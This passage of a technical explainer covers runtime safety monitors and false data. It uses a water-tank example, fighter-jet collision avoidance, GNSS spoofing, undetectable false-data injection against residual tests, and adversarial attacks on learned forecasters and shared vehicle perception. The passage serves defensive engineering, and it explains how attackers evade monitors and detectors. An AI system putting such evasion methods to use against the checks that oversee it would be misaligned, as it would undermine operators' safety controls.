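The tank's formula uses the true volume V, but the monitor has only the sensor's reading R. If the tank holds 850 and the sensor reads 650, the monitor calculates min(150, 920 − 650) = 150 and allows a request for full pumping. If demand is at its lowest, the tank reaches 980. Like the fixed rule, the monitor doesn't need the forecast, but it does need a reasonably accurate reading.

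If engineers can show that the reading, R, is never more than E from the true volume, the monitor can calculate the upper limit from R + E and the lower one from R − E. With E = 200, a reading of 650 gives an upper limit of 70, which is right for a tank at 850. However, the monitor also allows only 70 when the reading is accurate and 150 would be safe. If E exceeds 300 and the reading is in the middle of the range, no pump rate is safe for every volume the tank might hold.

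Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Imagine a stuck sensor that reads 550 whether the tank holds 210 or 890. At 210 the pump must deliver at least 110, and at 890 it must deliver at most 30. For two states that need different decisions like this,

a + b + δ ≥ 1,

where a is the monitor's risk of permitting something unsafe, b is its risk of failing to permit something useful, and δ measures how well the observations tell the two states apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The stuck sensor makes δ zero. A monitor that accepts a 1 percent risk of permitting something unsafe must then fail to permit a useful command at least 99 percent of the time.

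*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes a defence against falsified measurements that enforces the barrier condition for every state that remains plausible. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a drone that stayed out of unsafe regions while one of its two sensor units was under attack. Old readings also need wider margins, since the volume can change by up to 130 for every hour of delay. Safety is harder to enforce when the monitor relies on a learned model to describe the world, for instance from camera images. Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex layer for such systems but warn that perception errors carry over into the description the monitor uses.

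### An automatic pull-up for fighter jets

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have become disoriented or lost consciousness under high g-forces. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex-style switch in which the pilot is the unverified controller. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the flight computer takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.

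One flight-test programme included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flying, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in service. The laboratory, which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98 percent of these crashes.

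Auto GCAS did not help an F-16 pilot who took off into cloud near Osan, South Korea, on 6 May 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that a partial power loss about 11 seconds after take-off cut off data from the unit that combines satellite and inertial navigation. The main horizon display kept moving and gave no warning, but it was wrong. The pilot could not reconcile it with the standby display, lost track of which way was up, and ejected 710 feet above the ground with minor injuries. Auto GCAS had registered a fault when the power failed, and it could not recover the aircraft with the navigation unit offline. The power loss had deprived both the pilot and Auto GCAS of the same data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because they depend on the same thing.

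### Blending a pilot's commands with a backup

Auto GCAS takes over abruptly, which suits an emergency but not a system that has to work close to its limits for long periods. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual design, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out autonomous flight software. Their backup for staying inside a boundary is a level turn of 180 degrees. Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state x and calculates

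H(x) = the smaller of h_b(x_T) and the lowest value of h(x_t) for t between 0 and T.

Here x_t is the predicted state t seconds into the turn, T is how far ahead the simulation runs, h measures the margin to the nearest safety limit, and h_b is zero or more once the aircraft has completed the turn. If H(x) is zero or more, the aircraft can still turn away without crossing a limit. The command it receives is

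(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command, with λ = e^(−β max(0, H(x))),

where β is a positive constant that sets how early the backup gains influence. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

In September 2024 the aircraft made five flights covering 14 tests, in which a pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, cross a boundary on the map and pull more than 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and map limits in every test. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, and Guardrails sometimes intervened well before it needed to. These deliberate attempts to break the limits were a demanding test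 of the filter, but the flights did not include a learned controller.

### A learned controller that receives false positions

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested a barrier filter on a learned controller in simulation. Each run had about 65 delivery drones on crossing routes over a city. Every second, the controller on each drone chose to slow down, hold its speed or speed up to stay at least 100 metres from the others. They then added errors of up to 60 metres in each direction and 2 metres a second to the satellite navigation data, chosen to make approaching drones look safely apart.

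One study compared two defences. Both start by working out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the false data. The first checks the controller's chosen action against the barrier condition in that situation and replaces the action if it fails the check. The second gives the controller that situation as its input and accepts whatever action the controller chooses.

Replacing actions made no measurable difference to safety. When the filter was set for the largest possible errors but the data was nearly accurate, it overrode almost every decision, again with no measurable gain in safety. Correcting the input reduced near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, averaged over the levels of error tested, but raised them from 0.02 to 0.08 per run when the data was accurate. Correction also worked poorly when the filter was set for errors much smaller than the real ones.

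Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the barrier predicts only one second ahead, so it kept interrupting manoeuvres that the controller had learned to carry out over many seconds. The prediction also treats the other drone's speed as constant for that second, although that drone is making its own decisions. The tank's monitor has neither problem, because its calculation covers every permitted demand and always leaves a safe command for the next hour. Zongo and Wei do not reject barrier filters. They designed this one by hand and added it to a controller that was trained without one and had only three actions to choose from. They also note that filtering actions can support a formal guarantee that does not rely on the controller, whereas correcting the input cannot. The tank's operator could do both, by giving the controller the worst plausible level and still limiting the pump.

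### What the limits cost and what they miss

Planning for the worst case wastes capacity. When an afternoon really is hot, the town may use 100 cubic metres an hour, but at a volume of 850 the monitor still limits the pump to 70, even if electricity is cheap. Knowing more about the worst case can reduce this waste. If afternoon demand can never fall below 80, the upper limit becomes 980 − V, which is 130 at a volume of 850. The minimum demand has to come from a source such as meter records or known industrial use, because taking it from the weather forecast would make safety depend on the forecast again. Intervening too early is also a problem when a person is in control. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force required that Auto GCAS activate only when it has to.

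The physical model may also be wrong. If the tank's pump delivers 10 percent more than commanded, a permitted rate of 70 becomes 77 and the tank can reach 907. Limiting the command to 63 would prevent this if the error never exceeds 10 percent. Singletary and colleagues likewise say that an extra margin or a more detailed model of the controls would have prevented their g-limit overshoots. A monitor can also compare its predictions with what happens. A tank that starts at 850 and receives 70 should end the hour between 800 and 900. A reading outside that range means that the pump, the demand or the sensor is not behaving as assumed, but the monitor can detect this only after the hour is over.

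Harm that the model does not describe is harder to prevent. The tank could stay at 850 for weeks, well inside its envelope, while the water in it goes stale. A controller misled by false prices could swing the pump between 0 and 150 every few hours and wear it out. The model used in the VISTA tests left out changes in airspeed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack, which is a good solution once somebody has noticed the harm. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes a monitor for dangers that test pilots recognise but cannot easily write down. The monitor is calibrated on simulated flights and warns the pilot when trouble looks likely. Its warnings are statistical, so their reliability depends on how closely the simulated flights match the real ones.

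Finally, there may be no safe state to retreat to. A car can often stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a water tank keeps emptying. If the tank's pump loses power at a volume of 550 cubic metres, the town can drain it to 200 in under three hours, and the controller can do nothing to prevent it. The operator has to allow for such a failure when setting the envelope. To survive a four-hour pump failure at the highest demand, the tank must never hold less than 200 + 4 × 120 = 680 cubic metres. That leaves the controller a range of 680 to 900, less than a third of its previous range, so it can store less water when electricity is cheap. A standby generator for the pump might therefore be a better investment.

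## False sensor signals and measurements

The tank's monitor can allow for a wrong reading only if engineers know how large the error could be, but someone who sends a sensor a false signal chooses the size of the error. Operators therefore compare measurements with each other and with what is physically possible, and reject those that don't fit. This works well against a single bad sensor but can fail completely when several false measurements agree.

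### From a false signal to a command

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the radio signals of satellites whose positions it knows. Each signal carries the time it was sent, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite, at about 300 metres per microsecond. Because its clock is imprecise, the receiver must solve for the clock error as well as its three coordinates, which requires at least four satellites. GPS is the American system, and GNSS is the general term for GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts.

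Satellite navigation signals are easy to disrupt because they are weak by the time they arrive. Jamming covers them with noise, so the receiver can't compute a position. Spoofing sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real, so it computes a wrong position or time. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, treats spoofing as the greater safety risk. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working, but a spoofed receiver can supply a false position without any warning in the cockpit.

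In *GNSS RFI*, a Boeing presentation, Murphy (2026) traces how a false satellite position spreads through an aircraft's systems. The receiver feeds the inertial navigation system, the flight management computer, the autopilot, the displays, the terrain warning system and the transponder that broadcasts the aircraft's position. Some of these systems compare the position with other sensors, but engineers designed these checks for signal failures, and Murphy describes their effectiveness against spoofing as "unquantified". Many functions use the satellite time without cross-checking it.

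Navigation computers usually blend each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K is between 0 and 1. Blending smooths out noise, and it also delays the effect of a false measurement. Suppose the tank's controller used such an estimate with K = 0.2, predicted each hour's change exactly, and began to receive readings 200 cubic metres too low. The estimate would be 40 too low after one hour, 72 after two and 179 after ten. Once the readings were correct again, the error would take another ten hours to fall below 20.

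Errors also outlast the false signal on real aircraft, partly because some receivers are slow to recover. A workshop presentation published by ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, reported on 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74 percent were again broadcasting good position-quality values after leaving the area, but about 10 percent were still broadcasting the lowest value when they reached oceanic airspace.

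In a self-driving car, learned programs do much of the estimation. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, so light from an object 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds. A neural network groups the resulting points into objects, a tracker follows them, and a planner decides whether to brake. If the sensor accepts false light as an echo, the network may detect an obstacle on an empty road. If interference drowns out the real echoes, the network may miss a pedestrian. Ignoring a doubtful object could mean hitting someone, while braking hard for it could cause a crash from behind. Cameras can fail in similar ways, but a sign with misleading text is a different problem because the camera's image of it is accurate.

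### Interference with aircraft and ships

The best official record of recent interference with satellite navigation covers the Baltic region. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reports that interference affected 27.4 percent of flights there in April 2025, up from about 7.5 percent in May 2024, and 122,607 flights in the first four months of 2025. These figures include both jamming and spoofing. The paper traces the spoofing of 293 flights between November 2024 and February 2025 to a transmitter in Rostov, in southern Russia. Those aircraft broadcast false positions that showed them circling the city.

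The figures come from six states in the region that were complaining about Russia, but the UN's telecommunications agency also located the sources on Russian territory. According to Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency, ICAO's assembly concluded that Russia had violated the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation.

Boeing's monitoring software recorded a GPS problem on almost 30 percent of flights by 777s and 787s between June 2024 and May 2025 (90,532 of 305,510). Of the flights with problems, 72 percent lost the signal, 19 percent had position errors and 9 percent had date or time errors. Signal loss is the usual sign of jamming, and false positions and times are typical of spoofing, but the software does not record the cause. Murphy adds that receivers recovered before landing from 94 percent of signal losses but only 77 percent of date and time errors.

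IATA's figure for signal loss is much lower, at a provisional 57.1 per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021. The gap is probably due to different definitions of a loss and different aircraft and routes, since Boeing monitored only long-haul models. Incident reports suggest that spoofing is growing faster than jamming. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* gives increases of 193 percent for spoofing and 67 percent for jamming between 2023 and 2025. However, pilots' reports amounted to only 2.6 to 8.1 percent of the interference detected in the monitoring data that ICAO published in 2026.

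Spoofing is most dangerous near the ground. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), citing Aviation Week, says that EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. Spoofing may have affected an Airbus A319 descending towards Bacau in Romania on 2 December 2025. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from France's accident investigators, gives preliminary facts from the Romanian authorities. Both GPS units reported faults several times. The navigation system showed high accuracy, but the aircraft was about 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) to the right of the radio beam that marks the runway's centre line. The crew tried to rejoin the beam, received a terrain warning, climbed away and later landed safely. The notice does not give a cause, but the Romanian newspaper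 Deșteptarea reported that the airline's investigation pointed to GPS spoofing.

A false position can trigger a terrain warning over flat ground or prevent one near a mountain. EASA (2026) asks airlines to report cases in which a false warning led a crew to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control, because such a climb could bring the aircraft close to others. Ignoring warnings is also risky, because a crew that has learned to dismiss them may dismiss a real one.

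The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that maritime tracking firms suspected spoofing, though the ship's operator had not publicly confirmed it. According to gCaptain, a shipping news site, several ships had reported hours of GPS interference in the Red Sea the day before. It also cites an analysis in which false positions jumped by an average of 6,300 kilometres. A navigator would notice such a jump immediately but could miss a 500-metre error beside a reef.

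### The residual test

Electricity grid operators have long had to find bad readings among large numbers of meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard test, which starts from the measurement model

z = Hx + e.

Here x is the state the operator wants to know, z is the list of measurements and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a matrix, a grid of numbers that converts any state into the readings it would produce without errors. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the measurements, then subtracts the readings x̂ would produce from the actual measurements to get the residual, z − Hx̂. The norm of the residual is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, the operator assumes that at least one measurement is bad.

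Suppose the tank has three equally accurate level sensors. Each should show the same volume, so H is a column of three ones and the best estimate is the average of the readings. If the true volume is 600 cubic metres and the sensors read 600, 601 and 599, the estimate is 600. The residual is (0, 1, −1), and its norm is √2, or about 1.4.

If someone lowers the first reading by 200, the readings become 400, 601 and 599. The estimate falls to 533 and the norm rises to about 163, so the test detects the change easily.

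The threshold determines how often the test raises a false alarm. If the sensors' ordinary errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cubic metre, the false-alarm rate for this tank is

α = e^(−τ²/2).

A threshold of 3.03 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, or about one false alarm every four days if the test runs hourly. The table shows how well the test works at this threshold.

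| Change to the readings | Shift in the estimate | Chance of an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1% |
| One sensor lowered by 3 | 1 | 35% |
| One sensor lowered by 5 | 1.7 | 88% |
| One sensor lowered by 200 | 67 | almost 100% |
| All three lowered by 200 | 200 | 1% |

An attacker who controls one sensor can therefore do little without probably triggering an alarm. Raising the threshold to 5.3 would cut false alarms to less than one in a million and still catch a reading that is 200 too low. But no threshold helps in the case in the last row, where an alarm is no more likely than on an ordinary day.

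### False readings that agree with each other

Liu and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the measurements and chooses them so that

a = Hc

for some c. These are exactly the changes that would appear in the readings if the true state had moved by c. The best-fit estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Replacing z with z + Hc adds (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc to the estimate. This is simply c, because the first part cancels the rest. The new residual is then

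z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the same as the old one. Any test that looks only at the residual must give the same answer as before, however large c is.

For the tank, c = −200 means lowering all three readings by 200, to 400, 401 and 399. The residual is still (0, 1, −1) and its norm is still about 1.4, but the estimate falls to 400. The learned controller would then receive an estimate showing plenty of room to fill the tank using cheap electricity at night, although the tank is two-thirds full.

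This attack requires knowing H, which in a power grid depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, and altering the right combination of meters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both are difficult. In their simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, however, changing one chosen part of the estimate by a chosen amount usually required altering only ten meters. They used a simplified linear model of the grid, so the exact cancellation does not automatically carry over to the more accurate nonlinear models.

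The operator can rule out undetectable attacks on the tank by protecting one sensor so that the attacker cannot alter it. That sensor's entry in a must then be zero, and since its entry in H is 1, c must be zero as well. In a larger system each meter measures only part of the state, so the operator must protect at least as many meters as there are unknowns, chosen so that together they determine the whole state.

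Satellite navigation has the same weakness. A receiver that picks up more than four satellites can use the extra measurements for a residual test, which checks whether the distances agree. If one satellite's signal is wrong, its distance conflicts with the others. But a spoofer who imitates all the satellites as they would appear from one false location produces distances that agree, so the receiver can calculate that its position is accurate to within a few metres when it is wrong by kilometres.

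### How many false sensors an estimator can tolerate

Detecting that something is wrong is easier than finding out which readings are correct. Suppose an attacker lowers two of the tank's three readings by 200, leaving 400, 401 and 599. The norm of the residuals is about 162, so the alarm sounds. But the third reading, which is correct, has the largest residual. A program that discards the reading with the largest residual, a traditional method in power grids, would keep the two false readings, which agree almost perfectly.

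Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that no method can always recover a system's true state when half or more of its sensors are false. An estimator can be guaranteed to correct at most one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five. If two of four sensors show 600 and the other two show 400, either pair could be false, and no calculation can determine which.

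Some systems can correct fewer false sensors than this limit allows, because not every sensor measures everything. To correct q false sensors, any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation period. If they differ on only 2q, an attacker can make q of those sensors match the wrong state while the other q match the true one, and the system cannot tell which state is real. Observing for longer can help, because a difference that a sensor misses now may affect its readings a few steps later, but longer observation can never raise the limit above half of the sensors.

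This kind of guarantee is stronger than a detection rate measured in tests. Fawzi and colleagues allow the false readings to take any value, so the result holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the estimator works. But they assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, that the other sensors have no errors, and that the engineers have an exact linear model of the system. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data can take too long in a large system, so they propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. For one set of readings from the tank, this method gives the median. If the readings are 400, 601 and 599, the median is 599, which is much closer to the truth than the average of 533.

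The limit is a number of false sensors, and it can't be used to predict how many will be false at once. If each of three sensors independently gives a badly wrong reading once in 1,000 hours, two or more will be wrong together in only about three hours in a million. If all three are mounted on one bracket that slips once in 10,000 hours, they will be wrong together more than 30 times as often. The level instruments at Taum Sauk failed together in this way.

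The operator can sometimes keep the tank safe without knowing which sensor is right. As long as one of them is accurate, the true volume lies between the lowest and highest readings, give or take that sensor's normal error. The monitor can then permit only commands that are safe for every volume in that range. If the readings are 400, 401 and 599, every pump rate is safe for the next hour throughout the range, so the monitor doesn't have to block any. But an attacker who controls one sensor can make the range so wide that no command is safe throughout it, and the operator must then use a fallback.

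### Using different kinds of sensor

Mounting three identical water-level sensors on separate brackets keeps a problem with one bracket from affecting all three, but the same radio interference might still affect them all. The tank's owner could instead combine a pressure gauge at the bottom, an ultrasonic sensor above the water and a mechanical float. An attacker would then have to interfere with three different physical effects, or gain access to the network that carries the readings, to lower all three consistently. Using different sensors gives little protection if all three signals pass through one unprotected network device and the attacker controls it.

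Aircraft already carry different kinds of sensor, including inertial navigation systems, which measure acceleration and rotation. Radio interference cannot affect these measurements directly, but inertial errors grow with time, so the system can replace satellite navigation only for a while unless something else corrects it. A navigation computer that uses satellite positions for this correction can pass spoofing errors into the inertial result. IATA advises crews to check their position against ground radio beacons, inertial navigation, visual references and air traffic control. At Bacau, the beam from the ground gave a reference independent of GPS.

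A car can use radar to check its lidar. Radar uses radio waves and measures an object's speed directly from the change in their frequency. An object that appears on lidar but has no radar echo may be false, although radar can also miss real objects. Vin and colleagues tested a simulated emergency brake that took the median of three distance estimates, which tolerates one false sensor but not two. Position reports from nearby cars would add another view of the road, but they are also outside data.

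### Checking measurements against physics

Water that enters the tank either stays there or leaves, so an operator with flow meters on the inlet and outlet can compare the change in the level readings with the difference between the two flows. Suppose 70 cubic metres flow in and out each hour and each meter is accurate to within 1 percent. Over a day, the calculated change could be wrong by up to about 34 cubic metres. A level reading that drifts by 10 cubic metres an hour would be wrong by 240 after a day, so a daily comparison would reveal the drift even if each hourly change looked normal. An attacker could stay within the meters' tolerance by changing the reading by no more than 1.4 cubic metres an hour, but would then need over a week to create an error of 250. A weekly measurement by hand would reveal the change before the error got that large.

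These checks work only if the attacker does not also control the flow meters. They also miss an error that was present from the start, because the flows give only the change in volume. In the residual test, each meter adds a row to *H*, and the attacker has to find a vector *a* that fits all of the rows.

EASA maps spoofing by checking the positions that aircraft broadcast. If an aircraft could not physically have flown fast enough to get from one reported position to the next, at least one of the two is probably false. This check finds sudden jumps, but it would miss a false position that moves away from the true one at a plausible speed. To detect jamming, EASA looks for several aircraft in the same area that report poor position quality after a long period of good quality. Requiring several aircraft helps to rule out a single faulty receiver. In the week to 25 November 2026, EASA's list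 of the main affected airspace regions had 43 entries, from Helsinki to Mogadishu.

A solid object blocks a lidar's laser, so the sensor should not receive echoes from directly behind it. If the data contains a car-sized object and also echoes from the road just behind it, the object may be false. Rain, glass and partly hidden objects make this harder to judge, so a strict rule would sometimes reject a real object.

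### Authenticated navigation signals

An authenticated signal carries cryptographic data that lets a receiver check who sent it. Galileo, the European satellite system, offers this for its navigation messages through a service called OSNMA. A spoofer cannot invent a new message that passes the check. But a receiver calculates its position from the times when signals arrive. A spoofer can change those times by recording genuine signals and retransmitting them late, without altering the message. Message authentication therefore makes spoofing harder but still possible. It does not protect against jamming, which leaves the receiver with no usable signal to check.

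Airliners cannot yet benefit much. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* quotes the navigation researcher Todd Humphreys as saying that aircraft's built-in GPS receivers can use only one old civilian signal. Murphy expects a new generation of aircraft receivers, which use several frequencies and satellite systems, to have its first certifiable standard in early 2027. Boeing is also looking at antennas that can reduce reception from the direction of an interfering transmitter, which could help against both jamming and spoofing. Standards groups have only just begun joint work on these antennas, and one major problem is how to be sure that the position is still reliable while the antenna adjusts itself. Murphy concludes that satellite navigation can only become so robust, and that aircraft will still need other sources of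 position and time.

### Learned detectors and informed attackers

A learned detector classifies signals as genuine or false after training on examples of both. It can combine many small clues, such as signal strength, timing and noise, that would be hard to turn into a written rule. Its two main performance measures are the detection rate (the share of false signals it catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of genuine signals it wrongly flags).

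How useful these rates are depends on how common spoofing is. A hypothetical detector might catch spoofing on 99 percent of affected flights and raise false alarms on 1 percent of the others. If one flight in 1,000 meets spoofing, 100,000 flights produce 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9 percent of alarms are correct. In Boeing's data, nearly 6 percent of flights had position errors. If spoofing were that common, about 85 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An airline could reasonably tell crews to act on every alarm on routes with that much spoofing, but on routes where only one flight in 1,000 meets it, crews would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

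A detection rate also describes only the attacks in the test. A rate measured on recordings of past spoofing applies to attackers who behave like those in the recordings. An attacker with a copy of the detector can try different false signals on it in private and use one that passes. Repeated tries help the attacker, as they helped the retrying controllers that Wan and colleagues analysed, but the operator cannot count the attacker's failed attempts because they never reach the real system.

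Conventional checks need the same scrutiny. The residual test failed completely when Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the grid's layout. Murphy's term "unquantified" for the cross-checks on today's airliners means that operators lack even a detection rate for ordinary spoofing. Until an operator has results for a detector against attackers who know about it, it is reasonable to let an alarm tighten the tank's limits, but not to loosen them because no alarm has sounded.

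## Wrong data from online services and other machines

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message using a secret key. A receiver with the matching public key can check who sent the message and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether its content is true. If the tank's weather service signs a forecast of 24 degrees for a day that reaches 34, the signature is valid and the controller still plans for a mild day.

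A public weather station in Paris may have produced false data of this kind in April 2026. Instruments at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sharp, brief rise in temperature on the evenings of 6 and 15 April. According to DL News, the French weather agency Météo-France filed a complaint of tampering after examining one of the instruments and its data. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that a trader on Polymarket, a betting site, had made thousands of dollars from an unusual temperature spike. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that betting volume was more than double the usual level. If somebody did heat the sensor, a digital signature on the agency's reading would still have been valid. The suspected motive was to profit from bets, but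 any controller for a pump or power station that used the reading would have acted on it too.

A signature also does not reveal accidental errors, such as a reading from a sensor that has slipped out of place. The Safety-Critical Systems Club lists incidents in which data errors or the misuse of data played a part, including ships that ran aground and patients who received too much radiation.

### How a weather feed steers a demand forecast

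Electricity companies forecast demand to decide a day ahead which generators to start. A machine-learning model that forecasts demand typically uses past demand, the calendar and temperature forecasts. The temperature forecasts often come from an outside service, and anyone who can alter them can change the demand forecast without touching the company's software.

An attacker who can query the forecaster can work out which changes matter most. The attacker raises one temperature by a small amount δ, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two results:

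slope = [f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)] / 2δ,

where f is the forecaster and x is the original temperature. After repeating this for every temperature, the attacker moves each one by the largest amount that will escape notice, ε, in whichever direction pushes the forecast the desired way. For small changes, the forecast moves by about ε times the sum of the slopes, ignoring their signs.

Suppose a forecaster for the tank's town uses 24 hourly temperatures, and a one-degree rise in any of them raises or lowers the forecast by 0.5 cubic metres an hour, depending on the hour. Changing every temperature by 2 degrees, each in the direction that raises the forecast, adds 2 × 24 × 0.5 = 24 cubic metres an hour. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the forecast would typically move by 2 × 0.5 × √24, or about 5 cubic metres an hour. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) describes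 a test of a Californian demand forecaster with random temperature errors of typically 1 to 3 degrees Celsius. This test suits ordinary weather errors, but it can't show how the forecaster would respond to deliberately chosen ones.

Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, gave an early demonstration of how wrong weather data can mislead an AI forecaster. They trained three neural networks on hourly Swiss electricity demand, using temperatures for Zurich, Basel and other cities from an online weather service. The average error on unaltered data was 1.5 to 1.7 percent. They then changed the temperatures by at most 4 degrees Fahrenheit (2.2 degrees Celsius). Attacks that queried the forecaster raised the error to between 11.7 and 13.1 percent. Attacks that used a substitute model, trained on past data without querying the forecaster,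 raised it to between 9.0 and 12.7 percent.

They also used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators over ten weeks. Forecasts that were too high wasted money because the operator started generators it did not need. Forecasts that were too low left too few generators running, and the operator had to cut off some demand on 27 to 31 percent of days.

Those last figures are probably too high for a real grid. The simulated operator kept a reserve of only 3 percent and could not start more generators once the day had begun. The substitute model was also trained on the same data as the real one, which few outsiders would have. But the query attack, which did more damage, did not need that data.

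### False prices and false demand

The harm from a false forecast depends on how the plan uses it. A demand forecast can affect which plans are possible, because a power grid's generation has to match its demand, whereas a price forecast affects which of the possible plans is cheapest.

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied false price forecasts in a simulated factory that shifts production to hours when electricity is cheap. A neural network predicted German prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. Without an attack, the factory saved 3.2 to 8.3 percent of its electricity costs, depending on how much spare capacity it had. When Kortmann and Cramer altered the network's inputs by amounts a person would probably miss, the factory kept about 90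 percent of that saving. With changes five times as large, the version of the factory with the most spare capacity could lose all of it. The factory stayed within its production limits throughout, because those limits do not depend on the price.

One attack pushed the price forecast as far as possible from the original, which mostly moved the whole day's prices up or down. A "mirror" attack, which tried to turn the day's price curve upside down, caused less than half as much forecast error but cost the factory more.

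Suppose the tank's pump uses one megawatt-hour a day, and electricity costs 40 euros per megawatt-hour at night and 120 by day. If the forecast is 100 euros too low for every hour, night still looks cheaper, so the operator pumps then and pays 40 euros. If the forecast swaps the two prices, it is off by only 80 euros for every hour, but day now looks cheaper, so the operator pumps then and pays 120.

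False demand forecasts can keep customers without power after a blackout, as well as waste money. Operators reconnect customers in stages, and the available generators must meet the demand at every stage. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, divided a standard test network into four small grids and altered the weather data used to forecast demand. Changing between four and eight values made the restoration plan unworkable in three of the four grids. In the worst case, four changed values left 81 percent of a grid's demand without power.

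Very small forecast errors could cause these failures. With eight altered values, the forecast for the worst-affected grid was 2,822 kilowatts, less than 1 percent below the true demand of 2,844. The generators that were free to adjust could not increase their output fast enough to cover the difference. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast would be accurate without an attack, but forecasts that nobody has tampered with are often wrong by more than 1 percent. A plan this fragile therefore needs more reserve even without an attack.

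The weather service may itself be misled, because some forecasts now come from learned models that attackers could manipulate. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes how a few carefully altered observations could change extreme-weather forecasts from models like Google DeepMind's GenCast, while the input data as a whole looked normal. *FABLE* (2025) describes an attack that steers the forecast for chosen places towards chosen values. After such an attack, the service would sign and send a false forecast without knowing it was false.

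The tank's operator can compare the forecast with a second service, though both services may use the same weather stations. The operator can also check each forecast against the temperature a local thermometer later records. If daily forecast errors are independent and typically about 1.5 degrees, a constant bias of 2 degrees stands out after about six days. This check would not catch an attacker who acts on only one day. Another defence is to train the forecaster on altered data. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasting in which such training made models more resistant to such changes but less accurate on ordinary days.

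### Vehicles that share what they sense

Machines also exchange data directly. In cooperative perception, vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect things its own sensors cannot reach, such as a cyclist behind a parked lorry. They can share the raw points from their laser scanners, lists of detected objects, or feature maps, which are the numbers a neural network computes while turning the points into an object list. Raw points need the most bandwidth and object lists the least.

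*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who controls one vehicle in a group that shares perception data. The vehicle is a legitimate member, so its messages pass every identity check. The attacker tried to make a fake car appear in another vehicle's view, or a real one disappear, in 300 simulated scenarios for each goal. When the vehicles shared points or feature maps, the attacks succeeded 86 to 99 percent of the time. When they shared object lists, adding a fake car was easy, but removing a real one was almost impossible because the car stayed on the list if even one honest vehicle reported it.

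They also ran the attacks on data recorded with three real cars at a test site in Michigan. In one scenario, the driving software stopped for a car that did not exist. In another, it reported a collision after pulling out in front of a car that the attack had erased from the data.

### Checking vehicles against each other

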